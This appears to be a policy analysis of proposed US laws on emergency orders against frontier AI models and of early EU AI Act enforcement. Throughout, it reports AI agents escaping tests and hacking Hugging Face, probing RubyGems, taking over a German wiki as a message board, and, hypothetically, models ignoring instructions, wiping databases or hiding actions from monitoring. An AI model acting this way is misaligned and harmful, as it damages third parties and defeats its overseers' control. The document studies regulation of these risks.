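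- the practices or circumstances that create the risk, "with reasonable particularity";
- the basis for the order;
- what the developer must suspend or restrict;
- a timetable for compliance;
- the criteria for lifting the order;
- any corrective action that would end the imminent risk.

Anthropic complained in June that Commerce had given it no specific details of the danger. Under this bill, it would at least have known what to repair. The Secretary must also lift any part of an order whose removal would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill has no general rule that orders be proportionate, but this clause partly serves that purpose. For example, the Secretary would have to let hospitals keep using a model if doing so would not create such a risk.

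A developer couldn't avoid an order by altering the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to versions made by changing the weights, including by fine-tuning the model, merging it with another, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. It also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings. The bill sets no compute threshold for these derived models, so an order suspending a model would also cover a small model derived from it.

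That rule could be too broad, because companies often use one model to produce training data for the next. If Commerce suspended a model because it helped with weapons, the order could also cover its successor, even if the developer had trained the successor to refuse such requests. The Secretary could write an exception into the order, and would have to lift the order for the successor if that model posed no imminent catastrophic risk.

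An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them, such as a cloud company that hosts the model for the developer. It would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was running them independently. Section 8 doesn't authorise a recall or the destruction of weights, so an order against an open model would be of little use after release.

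Anyone who violated an order binding them would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A person who wilfully violated an order, or directed someone else to do so, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $10 million is about 7% of a day's revenue, so executives would probably worry more about prison. The Attorney General could also sue to enforce an order. If the government showed that a violation had occurred or was about to occur, the judge would have to order compliance without requiring the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

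### Referrals from outside assessors

Commerce would license "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers. A developer would need one if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The organization would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

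If an assessor concludes that a model fails this test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral and can issue an order without one. The Secretary's own finding doesn't involve weighing benefits, so even a very useful model could meet the conditions for an emergency order.

An assessor might hesitate to make a referral that could take its client's main product offline, but the bill counters this incentive by putting the assessor's licence at risk. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Licensed assessors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that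 causes death or serious injury.

Referrals would start slowly because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers already above the thresholds could wait until a year after the first licensed assessor was ready to take clients. The emergency power has no such delay, so for perhaps the first year and a half the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, the government's own tests and warnings from others.

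### One order through the calendar

The Secretary must begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, some form of hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close to allow these steps, the Secretary may skip them but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem after issuing the order.

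The table follows an order served on 1 March 2027, assuming that the developer and the Secretary both use nearly all the time they have.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The provisional order takes effect when Commerce serves it |
| 3 | 4 March | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | 11 March | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
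| 44 | 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 45 | 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 134 | 13 July | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |
| 224 | 11 October | The first renewal lapses, if it ran for the full 90 days |

An early hearing can end the provisional order sooner, because the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if that date falls before day 45. If a developer asked for a hearing on day 2 and got a decision on day 15, the order would lapse on day 22 unless the Secretary issued a final order within those seven days.

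At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. If the Secretary fails to decide on the request, no final order can follow, and the provisional order lapses on day 45. Under the Kill Switch bill, by contrast, the Secretary of Homeland Security can turn down a request for reconsideration by not responding to it.

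The final order requires the full written finding. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a model could stay offline for years. The developer may apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

### An order that no court could review

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in effect during the case unless the judge paused it.

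Under the bill, no court may review, limit or pause a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final order, and afterwards a court may consider the provisional order only in the case about the final one. If a provisional order lapses without a final one, no court ever rules on whether it was lawful. A company that earned $50 billion a year from one model could lose about $6 billion in 45 days without being able to argue in court that Commerce had misread the tests.

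The act makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company could argue, for example, that Congress had given the Secretary too much power. The exception doesn't clearly cover a complaint that one particular order violates the right to free speech. A judge might hear that complaint anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it intends to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. A company would have to wait for a final order before arguing in court that the evidence was weak.

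The bill includes some protections. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different, and Congress gets a copy of each provisional order within three days. But the official who conducts the hearing works for the Secretary, who issued the disputed order. The bill requires Commerce to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so the public might never see a provisional order or the reasons for it.

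Commerce's June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days and ended after the company made commitments to the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could use a provisional order in the same way, obtaining promises while the model was offline and letting the order end before any court could examine it. There is a good case for preventing courts from pausing an order in its first days, when the government may still be working out how dangerous the model is, but that case is much weaker by the fifth week. Congress could allow a court to pause a provisional order after the hearing decision, or after two weeks if the developer received no advance notice.

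### The exclusivity clause

The federal government could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. This rule would bind every federal agency and officer, "including the President". It would apply to any action whose purpose or effect is to suspend, restrict or put conditions on a developer's work with a model, if that risk is a substantial part of the reason. Officials couldn't rely on another statute unless it expressly referred to section 8. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the Washington district court.

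The clause protects developers by stopping officials from avoiding section 8's deadlines and hearings. Without it, a Secretary who couldn't justify a final order could use an older law with fewer conditions. But section 8 might prove too slow or too narrow in a real emergency, and officials would have no alternative. Whether Congress can restrict the President this way in every emergency is a constitutional question, though a president who acts against a statute is usually in a weak position in court.

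The clause would stop an official who openly relied on catastrophic risk, but it would be much less effective against one who gave a different reason. In June, Lutnick cited the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence. Under the bill, a future Secretary could give the same reason for an export order and argue that the clause didn't apply, since an intelligence agency might use a model for espionage that kills nobody. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that the real concern was catastrophic cyberattack, which could be hard if the government's evidence was secret.

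Agencies also keep their existing powers over smaller dangers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could still act against a company that deceived customers about a model.

The clause would conflict with the Kill Switch bill if Congress passed both. Suppose a model escaped its developer's control and the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a shutdown, partly because the model seemed about to cause a catastrophe. The Kill Switch bill doesn't mention section 8, so the developer could argue that the order was unenforceable. Congress could remove the conflict by referring to section 8 in the Kill Switch bill.

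### Does the bill act only on very large dangers?

*Congress moves at tech pace* puts its main criticism of the bill in a heading: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

The bill would require developers to give Commerce a lot of information. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident would be reportable even if they caused no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and the dangerous kind of deception that California also makes developers report. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so developers would have to decide for themselves what counts until Commerce gave guidance. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Commerce could demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time.

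If a company reported that its model had ignored instructions and wiped customers' databases, causing $200 million of damage, Commerce could demand a new assessment. But it would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk to order even a minor restriction under section 8. Officials could argue that a model which had ignored instructions once might do much worse later, since the finding covers possible harm as well as past harm. Without evidence for that, they couldn't use section 8. The single-incident rule also excludes dangers that add up slowly. A model that helped criminals carry out a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion of losses without meeting the threshold.

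The threshold is easier to meet for weapons. A nerve agent released in a crowded station could easily kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so a model that gave a beginner usable, non-public help with making one would probably qualify before any attack. The criticism applies best to fraud, moderate cyberattacks and odd behaviour whose consequences are still unclear.

The bill does offer one way to act on smaller dangers. Large developers must comply with their own safety frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction to make them. If a developer committed in its framework to suspending any model that concealed its actions from monitoring, a court could order the suspension without finding an imminent catastrophe. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could perhaps require such commitments. A company would object that this exceeded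 the Under Secretary's authority, and the Office of Rep. Trahan itself describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

An assessor's recommendations carry less force. A very large developer has 14 days after receiving a report to explain what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate, and the developer must send the opinion to Commerce. The bill doesn't require the developer to satisfy the assessor. If the opinion is negative but the danger is not an imminent catastrophe, Commerce has good documentation of the problem but no order it can issue to correct it.

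The criticism is therefore mostly right, because the Act uses one threshold for every kind of order. Requiring officials to find a danger of mass casualties makes sense before they take a model offline without court review, but it is far too strict for an order to repair a filter.

### Which state laws the bill would displace

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The June draft's preemption would have lasted three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but section 9 has no end date.

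California could argue that its law's obligations are not "new" because the law has been in force since January 2026. But the ban covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them. This and the sponsors' stated aim both suggest that a court would disagree.

Some developers could end up with neither a state nor a federal duty to publish a framework. California applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal framework and audit duties apply only to those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in AI spending would no longer have to publish a framework under state law, and federal law would not require one. It would still have to publish a federal report on each new model and report incidents to Commerce.

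In return, state attorneys general who opted in would receive the federal incident and assessment reports and could sue developers under the federal act for penalties of up to $1 million a day and for compliance injunctions. California's law provides no injunction against a developer that breaks its own framework. A suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would put a state's case on hold.

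Section 9 doesn't clearly prevent a state from stopping a dangerous model. New York's original RAISE Act would have let a court block a deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such a ban is not a rule on disclosure, audits or incident reports, so it may fall outside the three areas where section 9 preempts state law. Another sentence protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training or release. A developer would cite that sentence against the ban, but it describes what the bill leaves alone and doesn't preempt any more state law. A state permit requirement would be less likely to survive, because the section on audits covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a model be approved before release.

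ARI preferred the bill to the June draft but called the preemption language controversial. Section 8's high threshold makes that concern easier to understand, because states would lose part of their authority over frontier developers while the new federal power would cover only the largest dangers.

### Trahan's November revisions

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed revisions that respond to several of these criticisms. The revisions would add corrective orders that don't require an emergency, create an Office of AI Security, and preserve stronger state laws.

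Corrective orders would fill the most obvious gap. In the example of the deleted databases, Commerce could order the company to fix the fault while the service stayed online. The exclusivity clause wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only action based on an imminent catastrophic risk. The power's usefulness would depend on what Commerce had to find before using it. If Commerce had to show a violation of the act, the order would add little to the injunctions already in the July bill. If a serious risk were enough, Commerce could act against a developer that had fully complied with a weak framework. Companies would then have a strong claim to ordinary court review from the start, because without an emergency there is time for a judge to review a repair order.

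*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, points out that the July bill establishes the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. This official would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of assessors and changes to models, and would have to review every incident report from a developer. Yet the bill provides no staff and no general budget, only fees to cover the cost of the developer register. The Senate's 2024 bill, by comparison, would have authorised $50 million for its review office. An emergency power is of limited use if nobody in the department can quickly assess a technical report and tell the Secretary whether the danger is real.

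Preserving stronger state laws would make the federal rules a minimum. Developers would again face different requirements in different states, and courts would sometimes have to decide which law is stronger. For example, New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, while the federal bill allows $1 million but counts each day as a separate violation.

In August, Democratic co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was already seeking to add language on containing models, and he wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan still listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills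 Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's revisions would still need to pass both chambers as part of the bill, and like the Kill Switch bill, the FRONTIER Act expires on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

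## Other federal proposals from September 2025 to November 2026

Between September 2025 and November 2026, senators, House members and one AI company put forward five other plans for controlling the release of frontier models. They differ mainly in who would decide whether a developer may release a model and who would have to prove what. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Form | Who would decide | What someone would have to show |
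|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal, September 2025 | Introduced bill | No official; the law itself would bar release by developers outside a testing programme | The developer takes part and hands over the material officials request |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar, September 2026 | Senate draft, known from news reports | The government, with a challenge in federal court | The model is unsafe, by a standard still under negotiation |
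| AI Safety Board, September 2026 | Senate Democrats' bill | Unclear whether the board could refuse a release | The developer gave 45 days' access |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Leaked private draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model poses a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Outline by House members | The federal government, in an emergency | There is a serious and immediate danger |

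### Mandatory tests without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

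Developers would have to join the programme and give the Secretary the material needed for the tests, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that did not do both could not deploy its system, including by open-source release. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the minimum is less than 1% of a day's revenue. The bill doesn't specify how a higher fine would be set or how a developer could contest it.

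The ban would apply only to developers that did not cooperate with testing. Government testers would try to get past a model's safeguards and estimate how likely it was to escape control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons. They would give the developer a formal report. A developer that had cooperated could release the model immediately afterward, even if the report found serious risks. The Secretary could recommend ways to contain the model but could not order the developer to adopt them.

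The Secretary can't refuse a release but might still be able to delay one. The bill doesn't define participation or set a deadline for the tests, so the department could argue that a developer hasn't participated until the testers finish. The developer would reply that it had joined the programme and answered every request. If a court accepted the department's reading, the Secretary could hold up a release for months.

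The duty to cooperate begins before release, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. The department could demand information about a model that a company used only internally, and the company would face a fine for withholding it. But the bill would not let the department stop the training or the internal use.

The sponsors meant the programme to prepare for a permanent law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, with recommendations on standards and licensing. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence before writing rules is reasonable when dangers are distant, but it leaves officials unable to refuse a model if a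 test finds a serious danger in the first year.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems, and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley acknowledged that the administration was already doing some testing informally. He said he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

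### The AI Safety Board and 45 days' access

Senate Democrats proposed a bill for an AI Safety Board that would have had access to a model for 45 days before its release. Their attempt to pass it failed in the Senate at the end of September 2026. The June executive order provides for voluntary access up to 30 days before release.

It is unclear whether the board could have forbidden a release. If it could, the bill would have created an approval system like the one in the Senate's 2024 bill. If it couldn't, a board that found a serious danger on day 40 could have warned the developer, who could still have released the model on day 46. Officials would have needed some other law to block the release.

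An earlier bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require companies to give the government access to frontier models, but not to get its approval. Under the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), dated July, a company would give the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency would test the model and share "voluntary security guidance". The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to develop tests and best practices.

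Under Warner's bill, a company that skipped the access period would have seven days after a notice from the Attorney General to withdraw the model and hand it over for testing. Otherwise it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that the model stayed available without the agency's guidance. A developer that had published the weights couldn't withdraw the downloaded copies, so it might be unable to avoid the fine by withdrawing the model.

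All these access requirements are weak for models that a company doesn't release, because the 21 or 45 days count back from a release. A company that used a dangerous model only to build its successor would therefore face no deadline for providing access to it.

### A Senate draft with a power to block

Republican Senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated a stronger bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Semafor described the bill as the only viable option for AI safety legislation before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups commented on the text, but the senators had not published it when reporters described its terms in September.

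*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the bill, which cites two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

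The duty would apply to every covered developer at all times, including during design, but a breach might become apparent only after harm had occurred. A power to block would let officials act before release, perhaps even against a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution and still produced a dangerous model.

The power's strength would depend on details that the negotiators had not settled. A company would have much less protection if it had to prove its model safe than if the government had to prove it dangerous. The power would be weaker if the company could release the model while the case was pending, because a developer of open weights could then make the case pointless by publishing the weights on the day it sued.

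A central dispute was who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Republicans emphasised a role for industry. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was outside the negotiations, but Roll Call reported that she opposed a light-touch approach and letting a weak federal standard override state laws. On 11 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the bill was likely to face difficulties because of differences over how far it should go.

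The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said the senators had no bipartisan agreement yet. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, later relayed a claim by Punchbowl's unnamed sources that the senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the claim is true, one company had a large influence over the outcome, but opposition from Cantwell and the White House would have made the bill hard to pass anyway.

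### Anthropic's draft: prove it to a judge

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The company had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, under rules designed to prevent government overreach. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and that have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development.

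The draft's power to block is narrower. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C. would decide.

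*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest account of the test the judge would apply. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who assess the model. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, but they usually still give weight to an agency's technical judgements. Under the draft, the judge would not give Commerce's technical judgements that weight. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, but Commerce would still have to make its own case to the judge.

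The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. The omission would probably have a limited effect, because Commerce would already have had to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and no sensible judge would then ignore that risk. But the wording could still favour the developer in a close case, and a requirement to consider the harm from leaving the model available would be easy to add.

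Calvin's other objection is stronger. The draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, and would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. It would therefore probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. For example, a state attorney general can already try a public nuisance suit, and Commerce has shown that it can use export controls. Under the draft, if Commerce decided not to petition, nobody else could act on the grounds of catastrophic risk.

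Critics also objected to the draft's rules for evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to hold a government licence, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim still thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automating AI research.

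Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's June framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. Some ideas, including those in chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, were too new to put into legal language.

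Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so the omissions matter. Cimino's promised revision could answer the complaint about state powers, but it would not by itself change the requirement that Commerce go to court first.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

On 19 November 2026, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trahan proposed corrective orders and other changes to the FRONTIER Act the same day.

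The SAFE AI Act would give the government targeted emergency authority against serious and immediate danger. "Serious" could set a lower threshold than the catastrophic risk in Anthropic's draft. A model that helped criminals shut down a single hospital might present a serious danger without threatening 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. "Targeted" suggests that officials would restrict only a particular feature or group of users where that was enough. These interpretations are based on an outline, and a bill could define these words much more narrowly. A bill would also have to specify when a developer gets a hearing and whether an order stays in force until a court rules.

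### Agency first or court first

The proposals differ mainly on whether a model stays available while the government and its developer dispute the danger. Under the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills, an agency decides first, so the model can stay offline until the developer gets the order lifted. Under Anthropic's draft, a court decides first, and the model stays available until the government persuades a judge. The Senate draft seems closer to the two bills, since the government would decide and the company could then sue.

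Supporters of agency action have the better argument on speed. If Commerce learned on a Friday evening that a company would publish a model's weights on Monday, and that the model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, an official with the power to issue an order could stop the release on Saturday. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce's lawyers would have to prepare a petition, with witnesses who could explain the tests, and persuade a judge before Monday.

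Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. Whether the Commerce Department could get one under Anthropic's draft would depend on how the final bill fitted with those rules. A judge who had to decide every technical question afresh might hesitate to act on evidence gathered in a few hours. Delay would matter most for open weights, because nobody could retrieve them once they were released.

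An agency can employ people who test models every week, while a federal judge may never have seen a case about one. The judge would depend heavily on expert witnesses, and the developer's staff know the model better than anyone. But judges regularly decide patent and drug cases that involve difficult science, and cross-examination is a good way to expose a weak test. In June, for example, a judge could have asked Commerce whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done.

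An agency's expertise also depends on its budget. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a different proposal, under which a federal evaluator would test models before release but couldn't block them. Developers could proceed if the evaluator missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the testing requirement would have force only if the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An agency that could issue orders would have the same problem, because officials who couldn't finish their tests would have to either guess or let the model through.

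In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government provide independent testing at first because no private market for it exists yet. Approved private firms could take over the testing later, but the government would keep its authority to act. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise suggested that government-run tests could be quicker and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories.

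Even with better tests, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Standards would help under either approach, because an official or a judge could compare a model with a published requirement.

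Both approaches will produce mistakes. An agency may block a harmless model, and a judge may leave a dangerous one available. The judge's mistake is usually worse when the danger is a biological weapon, but that doesn't justify acting on weak evidence. An agency that can block models easily will block harmless ones more often, and each time it does, developers will become less willing to report their own bad test results.

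The strongest argument for involving a court is that it would guard against abuse, because federal judges have life tenure, while officials answer to a president who may dislike a particular company. Whatever the officials' motives for the June order, Anthropic received it without a hearing, and the company now understandably wants a judge involved before a shutdown. Hashim accepted that the executive branch had treated Anthropic capriciously, but thought the company's draft protected it to the public's detriment.

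However, a court can't stop a Commerce Secretary from declining to petition against a friendly developer, and under Anthropic's draft no state or other federal agency could bring the case instead. Letting several officials petition would fix this without giving any of them the power to shut down a model alone.

For other dangerous products, American law lets some agencies act on their own and requires others to go to court. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft with an immediate emergency order, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It acted three days after the second fatal crash, and after China and the EU had grounded the plane, so the power to act quickly doesn't ensure that officials will use it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to go to a federal court to act against a consumer product it considers imminently hazardous.

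A combination would work better for frontier models than either approach alone. Under US surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a court within seven days. An AI law could similarly let an agency stop a model immediately, with the order expiring after a week unless a judge confirmed it. The government could act over a weekend, and a developer that earned $50 billion a year would lose about $1 billion before a judge examined the evidence. A mistaken order would still be expensive, but far less so than under the FRONTIER Act, where 45 days without court review could cost the developer roughly $6 billion.

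### Congress in December 2026

Congress is in the "lame duck" period between the November election and the start of the next Congress on 3 January 2027. Cruz had said his bill with Thune and Klobuchar could be marked up in this period at the earliest. A bill that reached committee now would need votes in both chambers within weeks.

Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, so neither party can normally pass an AI law alone. Republican leaders were also sceptical of regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. President Trump called warnings about AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

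Democrats will control the House from January, which should make hearings and committee votes easier to get. Solender reported in September that Lieu had privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress and can change them then. The bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto.

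Until Congress acts, the government relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, including under the September accord, and on older laws such as export controls. The Commerce Department can therefore restrict a model before a court examines its evidence, as it did in June, and the developer has fewer rights to challenge the restriction than most of these proposals would give it.

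## EU enforcement since August 2026

Between 2 August and 6 December 2026, the European Commission used its new powers over general-purpose models only to ask questions. It did not announce any fines, binding commitments from providers, or requests for measures under Article 93, which range from repairing a model to recalling it. It was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations.

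### The first formal requests

For a year before August 2026, the AI Office held compliance talks with the largest developers, who supplied information even though they faced no penalty for refusing. When its powers took effect, the Office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers inside AI companies, and firms that build products on another company's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

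The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they bore the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

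- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with outside safety recommendations;
- how developers monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

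According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so this is probably how the Commission has chosen to use its power to fine.

### Incidents that companies did and didn't report

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, but the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had not filed a formal report on another case, involving the online software registry RubyGems. In September, independent researchers had published an account saying that OpenAI agents targeted the registry the previous May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had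 used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board for themselves. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesman referring to the report, so the company probably did file one.

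It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report either case. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that probes a registry without damaging it may cause none of these. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If they aren't, the AI Office could learn of a dangerous model only from journalists or outside researchers, as may have happened with RubyGems.

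### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) first reported on 12 October that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the questions as a first test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, says the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

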